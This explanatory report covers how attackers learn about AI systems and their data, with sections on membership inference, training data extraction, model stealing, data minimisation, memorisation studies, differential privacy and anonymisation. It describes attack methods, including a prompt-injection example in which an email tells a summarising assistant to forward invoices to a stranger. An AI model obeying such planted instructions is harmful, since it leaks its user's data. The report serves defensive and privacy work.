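# Limiting the Sensitive Information Available to Attackers of AI Systems

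## What attackers can learn about an AI system, and where they learn it

People who run AI systems hold information that attackers want. Some of it is worth stealing for its own sake, such as medical records or private messages. Some of it is technical, covering how the system works, who supplied its parts, and where it breaks. Limiting the information available to attackers means holding fewer sensitive records and revealing less technical detail. This idea is much older than AI, but AI systems complicate it because models absorb some of their training data and many of them constantly answer questions from strangers.

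Attackers can learn three kinds of information about an AI system. Sensitive data covers the training records, users' prompts, the logs of those prompts and any files or mailboxes that the system can open. Facts about the system include its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), the filters around it, its suppliers and its parent model (the published model that the developers trained further to make it). Facts about weaknesses include a phrase that gets past the filter or a software library with a known vulnerability.

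A thief can sell sensitive data directly. The name of a system's parent model is worth little to a buyer, but an attacker who knows it can practise on that model. Practice reveals weaknesses, and a weakness may give the attacker access to the data. If an operator protects only the data, attackers can still prepare in this way.

### How a model works, and how people attack one

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), divides a model's life into two stages. In training, an algorithm uses examples to adjust the parameters and shrink the gap between the model's outputs and the right answers. In deployment, the model receives new inputs and returns a label, a score or text. Outside programs usually reach it through an API, an interface that accepts a request,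 called a query, and sends back the output.

Many chatbots now have access to company databases or run as agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as search, files and email. An attacker who takes control of an agent can probably read anything the agent can.

Attackers differ in how much they know about an AI system. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a scale from open-box access, where the attacker has the architecture and all the parameters, to closed-box access, where the attacker can only send queries and see the answers. NIST calls these white-box and black-box, and places gray-box cases between them. For example, an attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have the entire model but know nothing about its training data. Attackers can also move along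 the scale. In an NCSC example, an attacker who works out the shape of the data a model expects gets slightly closer to open-box access.

Some attacks are practical with only closed-box access. In an evasion attack, an attacker slightly alters an input so that the model mislabels it. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to do this against closed-box classifiers.

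Evasion makes a model go wrong. Four other attacks bear more directly on information.

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Models tend to be a little more confident about examples they trained on, so an attacker can submit a record and check the confidence score the model returns. If a hospital trained its model only on cancer patients, confirming that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

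Training data extraction recovers the training examples themselves from a model's outputs or parameters. It depends on the model having memorised some examples closely enough to reproduce them.

In model stealing, which NIST calls model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build an imitation or estimate the model's parameters. The attacker gets a product without paying to develop it, and can also use the copy to practice attacks, since an attack that works on a copy can also work on the original.

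Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. For example, an email could contain a line telling the assistant that summarises it to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger. The NCSC recommends filtering what goes into a chat assistant and limiting the sensitive data the assistant can access. It also concedes that restrictions on prompts cannot rule out the attack, so limiting access is the more dependable measure.

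### One hospital and six places to break in

*SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), uses an imagined hospital to map where data can leak. The hospital collects patient data through paper forms, online surveys and medical devices, and it wants a model that predicts how likely each patient is to develop a certain disease. It cannot afford to train or run the model itself, so it hires a cloud provider to do both. An attacker might get in at six points in this process.

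Attackers can learn the most from the raw training data, as patients provide it. This data includes laboratory results, demographic details and device readings at full resolution, along with names and every field the hospital collected just in case. The attacker might intercept the data in transit or work at the hospital. Staab and colleagues leave the attacker's exact location out of their analysis because the patient's exposure is the same.

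Next the hospital prepares the records by merging some measurements, dropping others and removing direct identifiers. A breach at this point yields the preprocessed training data, and the harm depends on what the remaining fields reveal. Testing attacks on the data is a better way to judge this than counting the sensitive fields, since one field often predicts another. A tester can try to guess the original values from the reduced ones, single out one individual, or link a record to another dataset. Linking is the usual method of re-identification, which means putting a name back on a supposedly anonymous record. Staab and colleagues still see open questions with these tests. Nobody can be sure that the test attack comes close to the best possible attack, and it is unclear whether to measure the risk to the average patient or to the most exposed one.

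Once the model is running, new patients' measurements arrive as queries. An attacker who intercepts them may learn about fewer people at a time than the training set would reveal, but the information is current and concerns someone seeking a diagnosis. Data can also leak at this stage without an attacker. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*, describes how an employee put patient records into a tool the hospital had not approved. An investigation and offers of credit monitoring followed.

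The hospital also preprocesses each query before sending it to the cloud provider. An attacker at this fourth point sees the same reduced version as the provider. If the hospital doubts the provider, this preprocessing is its last chance to remove information from the query.

The fifth point is storage. The hospital may keep copies of training data and queries to improve the model later or to answer faster, and attackers can steal them at any time. Such archives can get very large. Aesto, an Alabama company that migrates and archives medical records, told US regulators that attackers had taken information on more than 9.5 million people. *Health data of more than 9.5 million people leaked from Aesto* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders broke into its cloud infrastructure between 2 and 18 December 2025 and that the breach affected at least 30 healthcare organisations. Aesto's archive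 was not an AI system, but the imagined hospital's stored copies would be the same sort of target. Suppliers of healthcare AI lose data as well. *US healthcare AI platform Xsolis confirms data breach that affects 1.4 million* (Fadilpašić, 2026) lists Social Security numbers and health insurance information among the losses.

The last source is the finished model, which leaks patient information only indirectly because it contains no table of names to read. An attacker can test whether a patient's record was in the training data or try to extract whole records. Two other attacks recover less. Model inversion recovers representative inputs, roughly what a typical patient with the disease looks like, while attribute inference recovers part of a real patient's record. Some of these attacks require only query access, not a stolen copy of the model.

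The order of these points matters when planning a defence. If a patient's device drops a field before sending the data, neither the hospital nor the cloud provider can leak it later. Protection applied during training covers much less. For example, differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. A cloud provider can use it during training so that the finished model leaks less about any one patient, but by then the hospital and the provider have both handled the records. Staab and colleagues note that a defence against a late attacker assumes every earlier party can be trusted.

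### What an attacker reads beforehand

Technical facts mostly get out by different routes from the sensitive data in the hospital example. Many of these routes are voluntary, such as marketing material, privacy policies, research papers and open source code. One of the NCSC's principles is "Minimise an adversary's knowledge", because reconnaissance is often the first stage of an attack. Publishing too much detail about a model's performance, architecture or training data helps an adversary develop an attack.

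Other specialists also treat reconnaissance as a separate step. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe ATLAS, a public knowledge base of the tactics that adversaries use against AI systems and the defences against them. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS. MITRE's *Reconnaissance*, the ATLAS entry for this tactic, defines it as including both active and passive information gathering, and lists tailoring an attack to the models the victim runs as one use of the information.

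In the NCSC's example of such tailoring, a company discloses that its service runs on a variant of a certain open source language model. An attacker downloads that parent model and so gains open-box access to a close relative of the target. The attacker develops an attack on the parent model and then tries it on the company's service, which is known as a transfer attack. MITRE observes that this kind of preparation is difficult to counter because adversaries can do some of it offline. The company may see nothing until the attacker targets its service, so withholding the parent model's name is one of the few precautions it could have taken earlier.

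The NCSC points to two cases documented in ATLAS in which attackers worked from public information. In one, they evaded an email filter made by the security firm Proofpoint, and in the other, they replicated OpenAI's language model GPT-2.

The NCSC accepts that sharing designs and findings benefits everyone who builds these systems, and it asks organisations to weigh that benefit against the risk and to review material before they release it. It also admits that secrecy often comes too late, because machine learning grew out of academic research, where people publish, and the details of many working models may already be public. People have long debated how much security comes from withholding technical detail, and it is reasonable to have that debate about AI.

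### The legal rules on personal data

European law encourages the same approach for personal data, to protect individuals' rights as well as to keep thieves out. Personal data is any information that can be linked, directly or indirectly, to an identifiable person. Staab and colleagues note that this includes IP addresses, cookies and records of online behaviour, so the hospital's logs of who queried its model may fall under the rules, as the laboratory results do.

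Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) contains the two rules that matter most here. Under "data minimisation", personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose for which the organisation processes them. Under "storage limitation", the organisation may keep data "in a form which permits identification of data subjects" (the people the data describe) "for no longer than is necessary" for that purpose. It may keep them longer only for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, and only with safeguards.

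So the hospital may not collect a field just because it might be useful, or keep an identifiable record indefinitely just because nobody has deleted it. It must also be able to show that it complies.

Some of this is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, one of which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

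Security agencies give similar advice. *AI Data Security* (2025) is by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It lists data minimisation and anonymisation among the measures for the data collection stage, and secure deletion under day-to-day operation.

### Why cut both, and what it costs

Revealing less technical detail makes an attack harder to prepare, and holding less data limits what a successful attack can obtain. An operator has reason to do both, because nobody can promise that an attack will fail. NIST points out that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the security proofs that parts of cryptography have. Engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new technique may defeat them. An attacker cannot obtain a record that the hospital never collected, whatever happens to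 the model, and cannot plan around a supplier whose name never became public.

Limiting the information available to attackers can make a system less useful or harder to monitor. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that, in the limit, privacy and usefulness are fundamentally at odds, since a disease predictor trained on no data would protect every patient's privacy but could not predict disease. They add that, well short of that limit, careful minimisation can often improve a model's performance and lower storage costs. The NSA warns that differential privacy involves a trade-off between protecting the training data and accuracy on the task. The NCSC points out that detailed outputs help a hospital's engineers notice quickly when the model has gone wrong, but attackers use the same outputs to build their attacks.

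## Cutting the personal data used to train a model

The best time to protect patients' data is before training starts, but it is hard to tell which fields the model can do without. The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose, but it does not explain how to determine what is necessary for a statistical model. Engineers also tend to collect everything in case it helps.

### Finding out what the model needs

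The procedure starts with a purpose precise enough to rule out some data. "Predicting disease" is too broad to do this. The hospital from the previous section could instead write that the model should predict, at a routine check-up, whether a patient will develop the disease within five years, accurately enough to decide who gets a scan. Without an accuracy target, a field that improves accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point would still count as useful.

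Next, the hospital lists the data it holds. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to first map every machine learning process that might use personal data. It also says technical teams should record each movement of the data and delete intermediate files, such as compressed copies made for a transfer, once nobody needs them.

The hospital then tests what each field adds. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, suggests in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) using existing knowledge of the subject to guess which types of data are relevant, then checking that guess before full training. The hospital would base its guess on the medical literature. Its engineers would then train the model with and without each field and compare accuracy on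 patients whose data was not used in training. They should also test fields in groups. If two blood measurements carry the same information, removing either one will seem harmless, but removing both may make the model much less accurate.

The engineers drop personal data that adds little and make the rest less precise. The EDPS gives examples such as using a county instead of a town, or an age bracket instead of an exact age.

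Finally, they measure what still leaks, because a smaller dataset can look safer without being safer. *Only What's Necessary* (Aslam, Ray and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which reducing the volume of data did not guarantee any gain in privacy. It also criticises much of the research on minimisation for concentrating on shrinking datasets and paying limited attention to measurable privacy risk.

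Aslam and colleagues apply the whole procedure to security cameras in their own project. They wanted software to spot unusual events while exposing as little as possible about the people on film. They tried many settings, such as skipping frames, removing the background, blurring and lowering the resolution. For each setting, they gave the reduced video to one model that looked for unusual events and another that tried to infer private attributes such as gender and skin tone. They trained the second model afresh each time, because a model that has only seen sharp faces will fail on blurred ones and make the blurring look more protective than it is. They then discarded any setting that another one matched or beat on every measure. One of their rules for choosing among the rest is to take the most accurate setting whose leakage stays under a fixed limit.

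This procedure requires somebody to collect a field before finding out that it is unnecessary. Staab and colleagues point out that conventional methods for selecting fields assume the collector already holds all the raw data. The hospital could reduce this problem by running its tests on a few thousand volunteers, then collecting only the fields found necessary from everyone else.

### Fewer records, less detail or a different form

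Staab and colleagues classify minimisation by what it takes away. Horizontal minimisation removes whole records. Vertical minimisation reduces the detail in each record by leaving out a field, replacing an exact value with a range, or adding random noise. Transformative minimisation turns records into a form people cannot read directly, such as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the records.

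Removing people's records from the training data fully protects those people, but it does not protect anyone whose records remain, because those records are as detailed as before. It can even increase the risk to the people who remain. If engineers still train the model for as long as they had planned, they use each remaining record more often, which makes the model more likely to memorise it.

The table uses invented figures to show how the hospital might compare its options. The hospital starts with 40,000 records of 60 fields each. A tester tries to guess from the reduced records which patients have had a psychiatric admission, which no field lists. Half the patients in the test have had one, so blind guessing succeeds 50 per cent of the time.

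| Training data (invented example) | Accuracy of disease prediction | Success of the test attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 records, 60 fields | 86.0% | 81% |
| 20,000 records, 60 fields | 85.2% | 81% for those who remain |
| 40,000 records, 20 fields | 85.7% | 66% |
| 40,000 records, 20 fields, with age bands and districts | 85.1% | 58% |
| 40,000 records, 8 fields | 79.0% | 54% |

Dropping 40 fields lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and removes almost half of the attacker's advantage over guessing. Halving the number of records lowers accuracy more and leaves 20,000 patients as exposed as before, though it protects the other 20,000. Going down to eight fields is not worthwhile, since accuracy falls by another six points for only four points of protection. If the hospital had set a limit of 60 per cent on the attack, it would choose the fourth row.

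These averages can hide a patient with a very unusual record, whom an attacker might identify every time. The test also covers only attackers who steal the reduced records.

Transformed data need the same testing, because data that look unreadable may still be unsafe. In federated learning, patients' devices keep the records and send the hospital only updates to the model. Staab and colleagues report that a curious recipient can extract full training examples from such an update. They also warn that a model trained to produce synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, can memorise real patients' records, especially when the training set is small. Synthetic records would therefore be riskier for a clinic with 300 patients who have the same rare disease, even though such a clinic might be especially keen to share them.

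### Why models memorise some examples

Training raises the probability that a language model gives to the text in each example. When thousands of examples contain similar sentences, they shift the parameters in a similar direction, and each example has little effect of its own.

This averaging works less well for two kinds of example. A repeated string pushes the parameters each time it appears. A rare example, such as a patient with a strange combination of test results, has almost nothing similar in the data, so the model may only get it right by storing it. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2020 that when data have a long tail of rare cases, as natural data usually do, a learner must memorise some individual labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new cases (cited in Levi and Dagan, 2026, *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*).

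An email signature can be both rare and duplicated, since its owner attaches the same unusual string to every message. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare or unique sequences, duplicates, larger models and longer prompts among the factors that raise measured memorisation.

The ICO mentions another cause, overfitting, in which a model fits the details of its training data too closely. Too many fields or too few examples can cause overfitting, which is another reason to drop fields and to be careful about dropping records. But the ICO adds that models can be vulnerable even without overfitting.

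### What extraction studies have found

To measure memorisation, researchers usually give a model the words that came before a piece of personal data in its training text and check whether it produces that data next. They need the training data to tell a real phone number from an invented one. Few developers of modern models publish theirs, so even the 2026 studies mostly test older and smaller models, such as GPT-J-6B from 2021 and the Pythia family from 2023. These studies explain the mechanism of memorisation well but do not give a leakage rate for the leading models of late 2026.

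In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes emails from the energy company Enron. They compiled 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occur in both the original Enron emails and the Pile. They then prompted each model 5,000 times per run and counted how many of these addresses and numbers appeared in its output. One prompt was an email header with every field blank, which an attacker could write without knowing anything about Enron. With this prompt, GPT-J-6B produced 374 different real addresses on average over three runs. Using the opening words of real training emails instead raised the address count only slightly, to 413, but more than doubled the phone number count, from 76 to 180.

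Larger models leaked more. Four of the seven models came from the Pythia family and differed only in size. With the blank header, the model with 70 million parameters returned about one real address per run, the one with 160 million returned 6, the one with 410 million returned 88, and the one with 1.4 billion returned 263.

Across all the runs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 0.2 per cent of the addresses that appeared once in the training data and 26.9 per cent of those that appeared 50 times or more. The recovery rate changed little between one and 13 appearances, then rose steeply. The fifth of addresses that appeared most often made up 83 per cent of those recovered.

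The study also shows that counting strings that look like email addresses is a bad way to measure leakage, because it can easily exaggerate the amount. With a different set of prompts, a 1.3-billion-parameter model produced an average of 1,632 such strings per run, but only 27 were on the list of real addresses. The list covers only Enron, so some of the others could be real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile.

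Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, used the same collection and checked by hand that each item was genuine, which left 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. They gave models up to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the text before each item. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, repeated 13.6 per cent of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, repeated 2.7 per cent. Models repeated email addresses most often, at almost 20 per cent for the largest model, and repeated no more than 5 per cent of phone numbers.

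However, a model can complete an email address without remembering it. If the preceding text contains the name Jane Doe, a model that has learned how people form addresses may well produce janedoe@example.com. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such guesses from memory in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* They calculated how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt, then looked at the success rate where the overlap was small. They tested 32 languages and models of up to 13 billion parameters.

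Even before this correction, the largest model completed only about 1 per cent of email addresses and 0.2 per cent of phone numbers. The successes came almost entirely from prompts that contained most of the answer, for instance by including a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with less overlap, the rate fell to nearly zero in every language. The models could also complete addresses that were never in their training data if the hints were strong enough. In another test, the researchers simply asked the models for lists of personal email addresses or phone numbers. The rate of true hits stayed below 1 per cent, and many of the results were generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@".

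The criticism applies to Subramani and colleagues, whose prompts may well have included people's names. It applies less well to the blank header, which contains no names. Makhlouf and colleagues accept that a model may have produced some addresses by following Enron's usual first-name-and-surname pattern. But this does not easily explain why addresses that appeared 50 times came back more than a hundred times as often as those that appeared once. Most likely, models memorise heavily repeated strings, while much of the apparent leakage of other personal data is guesswork.

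Whether a model memorised an address or inferred it may not matter much to the person whose address is revealed. The difference matters a lot for minimisation, because deleting a record from the training data stops a model from memorising the address but not from inferring it.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) mentions open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that memorised certain copyrighted books so thoroughly that researchers could reconstruct them almost completely. An attacker can ask a model for the same item many times, but the paper notes that most tests ask only once, which may not reflect how people really use a model.

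The hospital has a more specific concern because it would probably fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on the hospital's own records. Luo and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) did, and found that models memorised personal data that appeared only in the input half of the training examples, which the model reads but does not have to produce. A model can therefore memorise a patient's name at the top of a referral letter even if its task is only to label the letter as urgent. The effect varied between models, and for those with 8 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of items of personal data that appeared in their output.

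### Removing duplicates and filtering personal data

If repetition drives memorisation, removing duplicates should be an easy defence, and the steep rise after 13 appearances suggests that the most frequent strings deserve the most attention. The usual method deletes documents that are identical or nearly so. It catches an email that someone stored twice but misses a signature repeated at the bottom of 50 different emails. The version of the Enron data in the Pile had already had some duplicates removed, yet 4,422 addresses still appeared in it 50 times or more. Engineers have to count individual strings to find these repeats.

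The repetition that deduplication removes can also return during training. Staab and colleagues warn that shrinking a dataset while keeping the same training budget increases the repetition of the remaining data. The model makes more passes over the smaller set, so it still sees the same text repeatedly.

A filter searches the training text for personal data and removes or replaces what it finds. Models trained to recognise personal data do this slightly better than simple patterns, such as "ten digits in the format of a North American phone number". But Subramani and colleagues call these models infeasibly slow for collections the size of the Pile, which has 383 billion tokens, so developers rely on patterns instead.

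These patterns make many mistakes. Subramani and colleagues wrote improved ones and checked a sample of the results by hand. They estimated that about 12.6 million of the 16.4 million email addresses their filter flagged in the Pile were real. For phone numbers without a country code, they estimated only about 278,000 out of 1.28 million, so deleting everything the filter flags would remove between three and four other strings for every real phone number. For example, the filter wrongly flagged 2147483647, the largest value of a common type of integer, because it begins with a Dallas area code.

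The audit looked only at what the filters flagged, so it does not measure how much they missed. The filters also cannot detect descriptions that identify a person without digits or an @ sign, such as "the only heart surgeon in the village". Handling such text is a task for anonymisation.

### Differential privacy

Every method described so far is evaluated with test attacks, and someone may later invent a better attack. Differential privacy adds randomness to training to limit how much one person's data can influence the model. This limit holds against any attack on the finished model, including ones not yet invented.

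Let A be the training algorithm, let X and X′ be two datasets that differ in only one record, and let O be any set of possible results. The algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such X, X′ and O,

Pr[A(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be, and smaller values give more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes in which that limit fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, the hospital could publish one randomly chosen record out of 40,000 and still satisfy the inequality, with ε at 0 and δ at 1/40,000, although one patient would lose all privacy.

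If ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who starts out thinking it equally likely that a certain patient's record was or was not in a hospital's training data can become at most about 73 per cent sure that it was. Whatever model the hospital publishes, it was at most e¹, or about 2.72, times as likely to come from the data with the record as from the data without it. Under Bayes' rule, the attacker multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio, which gives odds of at most 2.72 to 1, or a probability of 2.72 ÷ 3.72. By the same reasoning, the attacker's belief cannot fall below about 27 per cent.

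The ceiling rises quickly with ε, from about 52 per cent at 0.1 to about 88 per cent at 2 and above 99.99 per cent at 10. A ceiling that high guarantees almost no protection, though real attacks may fall far short of it.

The guarantee has two often overlooked limits. First, it covers one record, and a person may have several. Two records at ε = 1 allow a ratio of e², so the ceiling for a patient who visited twice is 88 per cent. Duplicates therefore weaken differential privacy too. Second, the guarantee limits only the effect of a person's record, so the model can still reveal general facts. If the model shows that smokers in a certain district often develop the disease, an attacker who knows that a patient smokes and lives there learns something about that patient's risk, even if the patient was never in the data.

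The standard method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Google used to train its private language model, according to the company's *VaultGemma 1B*. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, the direction and size of the change in the parameters that would reduce the error. DP-SGD calculates a separate gradient for each example, clips any that exceed a maximum length, and adds random noise to their sum before updating the model. With a maximum length of 1, a typical patient's gradient of length 0.8 stays as it is, while an unusual patient's gradient of length 12 shrinks to 1. Because no example can contribute more than 1, noise on a comparable scale can hide whether any one example was in the training data. The engineers add up the privacy loss over all the training steps to get the final ε.

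Clipping has the most effect on rare examples, which limits memorisation as intended but also means that the model learns less about rare cases. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, writes that with meaningful settings the method can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma*, the noise also makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation. Staab and colleagues add that a differentially private model needs more data to reach a given accuracy, so the hospital may have to collect more patients' records to protect each patient better. Removing irrelevant fields, however, helps private training.

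These drawbacks have kept private language models small. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that was the largest open-weight language model fully trained with differential privacy when Google released it. The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI* put its performance at roughly the level of non-private models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma, with an ε of 2, stated a larger share of inaccurate facts than every non-private Gemma model in the comparison. The training algorithm treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail, so it is hard to see how the method could suppress one and keep the other.

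Google's own tests found no detectable memorisation in VaultGemma. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi accept that this result is consistent with the privacy guarantee for single records, but argue that the tests probably missed the sequences the model was most likely to memorise.

### How serious are attacks on models?

With drawbacks this large, the hospital needs to know whether the attacks are realistic. Domingo-Ferrer argues that they mostly are not, and that European rules wrongly treat publishing a model as equal in risk to publishing its training data.

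Domingo-Ferrer argues that membership inference can reveal a person's sensitive information only if the training data cover the entire population and all the records matching that person show similar values for that information. Suppose Alice finds a training record that matches her neighbour Neil's age, job and postcode. If the data cover only part of the population, the record may belong to somebody else with the same details, and Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data cover everyone, Alice already knows that Neil is in them. She could still learn his income, but only if all the matching records show a similar one. Real training sets rarely meet both conditions. Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review that found no attack that worked reliably, and without excessive computation, against accurate models that did not overfit.

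Reconstructing whole records looks harder still. An attacker could try every possible record and run a membership test on each, but a record with 64 bits of information would be as hard to find this way as a 64-bit cryptographic key. The best membership tests also require the attacker to train several more models. If a model produces something that looks like a record, an attacker without the original data has no objective way to confirm that it is real. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that defences that severely reduce accuracy, such as differential privacy, may often be unnecessary.

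Luo and colleagues' results support part of this case. They ran eight kinds of membership inference on text containing email addresses and scored each on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The average scores were between 0.5 and 0.6.

In *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (2026), France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, says the most likely risks today are in the ordinary parts of a system, such as backups and interfaces. It adds that exploiting a software flaw to reach the training data can be easier than membership inference.

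There are several good replies to the sceptics. An attacker does not always need certainty. An insurer that raises its estimate of the chance that a person is ill from 5 to 60 per cent may act on that estimate, even if the person can plausibly deny being ill. Merely knowing that someone's record was in the training data can also reveal a diagnosis, as with the cancer patients in the previous section, though the ICO sees less risk when the data cover the general population. Domingo-Ferrer cites a study that found membership inference barely better than chance against the original training data of language models but far more effective against data used for fine-tuning.

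Extracting text from a model is also not much like guessing a cryptographic key. Prompting GPT-J-6B with the blank header produced hundreds of real email addresses without any search through possible strings, because the model generated likely ones. Confirming the addresses is difficult, since only 7.5 per cent of those in these runs were on the Enron list. But some kinds of data are easy to confirm, and a spammer can simply write to every address.

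The sceptics' case against differentially private training is also weakest for unusual people. Carlini and colleagues found in 2019 that only differentially private training eliminated memorisation, but a later study balanced privacy and accuracy better using ordinary methods of preventing overfitting. Domingo-Ferrer attributes part of the conflict to the random strings planted in the 2019 experiment's training data, which were probably outliers and therefore easy to detect. But a patient with a rare disease is also an outlier, and Domingo-Ferrer agrees that outliers are more sensitive.

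In November 2026, Levi and Dagan published a theoretical reply, proving that under certain conditions an attacker can reconstruct training data using only a good enough membership test. The attacker runs the test on a list of candidate records and keeps those that pass. For n training records and a failure probability of about δ (a different quantity from the δ of differential privacy), the list has n²/δ candidates, and the test must have a probability of no more than about δ²/n² of wrongly accepting a candidate. With n at 1,000 and δ at 0.01, that means 100 million candidates and roughly one false alarm in 10 billion tests. The attacker can then expect to finish with no false records and about as large a share of the real ones as the test can detect. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the attacker would instead finish with about a million false records and at most 1,000 real ones.

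Levi and Dagan also answer the objection about endless searches. They construct data that fall into a manageable number of categories, each with an enormous number of members, and show how an attacker can work out one candidate per category instead of trying every member. They prove that, for a standard class of learning problems, any method that learns accurately on every kind of data must, on some kinds, let an attacker efficiently reconstruct a constant fraction of its training records.

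"On some of them" is a large qualification. In the proof, the adversary designs the distribution that the data come from and knows its parameters, whereas someone attacking the hospital cannot choose how its patient data are distributed. No membership test in the study by Luo and colleagues came close to the required accuracy. The theorem shows that accurate learning alone cannot guarantee safety from reconstruction, but it does not show that an attack on a typical medical model would succeed.

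If, as the CNIL remarks, a thief is more likely to break into a backup than to query the model, the hospital should start by dropping the 40 fields. This protects patients against both attacks, and the CNIL says that minimisation limits the consequences of a breach. Differentially private training does not protect the original records in the backup. It is easier to justify when the hospital fine-tunes a model on a small group where membership reveals a diagnosis, and especially when it plans to publish the parameters, since it cannot recall them if a better attack appears.

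## Anonymising text and records

After dropping 40 fields, the hospital still holds 20 about each patient, along with doctors' letters describing them. It may want to train a model on this material, share it with researchers or publish it. Anonymisation means changing data so that nobody can identify the people in it by any means reasonably likely to be used. Many publishers have only deleted names, which was already inadequate for detailed records 25 years ago. Language models that can search the web have made it inadequate for ordinary text too.

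### Six ways to treat a patient's letter

Suppose a doctor writes, "Maria Keane, 34, runs the only bakery in Northfield and has had diabetes since March." The hospital has six options for anonymising this sentence, and the later ones generally protect her better but leave researchers with less information.

Pseudonymisation replaces a patient's name with a code, such as patient 20417, and the hospital stores the key that reverses the codes separately. Doctors can still follow one patient over several visits, and the hospital can contact the patient if a researcher notices something urgent. However, a thief who steals the key can reverse every code, and someone who knows the area may recognise a patient from other details in the record without the key.

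Masking uses a filter, like those applied to training text, to remove the names of people, places and organisations. It would delete "Maria Keane" and "Northfield" but leave "the only bakery", because it is not a name.

Generalisation makes details less precise, so the letter describes a woman in her thirties who runs a small business. This hides Maria much better. But a researcher studying how early shifts affect diabetes would no longer know that she is a baker.

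Swapping replaces people's details with false ones. In a table, engineers can exchange the districts of two patients, which keeps the number of patients in each district correct but weakens any real link between district and disease. In a letter, they can change a baker's occupation to florist. Readers then cannot tell which details are true, and the false ones may describe a real florist.

Synthesis replaces the real letters with artificial ones. The model that generates them may have memorised details about real patients, though differentially private training can limit this risk. Also, if a model writes a fictional letter around the facts of Maria's life, those facts still point to her.

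Finally, the hospital can decline to release the data, or let researchers analyse it only on the hospital's own computers.

### k-anonymity

A hospital that generalises its records has to decide how far to go. The best-known rule for this is k-anonymity, which concerns quasi-identifiers. These are details such as age, sex and district that don't name anyone but that an outsider might know and combine. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k rows. An attacker who knows only Maria's quasi-identifiers will then find at least k matching rows, and has at most a 1 in k chance of picking hers.

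In this invented example, the hospital releases the last three columns and treats age and district as quasi-identifiers.

| Patient (not released) | Age | District | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, 34 | 30–39 | North | Diabetes |
| Tom, 38 | 30–39 | North | Asthma |
| Walter, 61 | 60–69 | South | Lung cancer |
| Ruth, 64 | 60–69 | South | Lung cancer |
| Ivan, 67 | 60–69 | South | Lung cancer |

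The smaller group has two rows, so the table is 2-anonymous. Walter's neighbour knows roughly how old he is, where he lives and that he went to this hospital. The neighbour cannot tell which of the last three rows is Walter's, but all three have the same diagnosis, so the neighbour still learns what it is.

A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires several different diagnoses in each group. Maria's group already has two, but outside data can still expose her. Suppose she also attends a clinic that publishes its own 2-anonymous table, in which the two patients in their thirties from North have diabetes and migraine. Someone who knows she went to both places can infer that she has diabetes, because it is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups. Neither publisher could have found this problem by checking its own table.

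The rule also becomes impractical as the number of fields grows. Twenty yes-or-no fields allow 1,048,576 combinations. If 40,000 patients were spread across them at random, about 96 per cent would have a combination to themselves. Real medical fields are correlated, so the share would be lower, but the hospital would still have to blur or delete a great deal of data to put every patient in a group. The rule is even harder to apply to free text, because nobody can list in advance which phrases an outsider might recognise.

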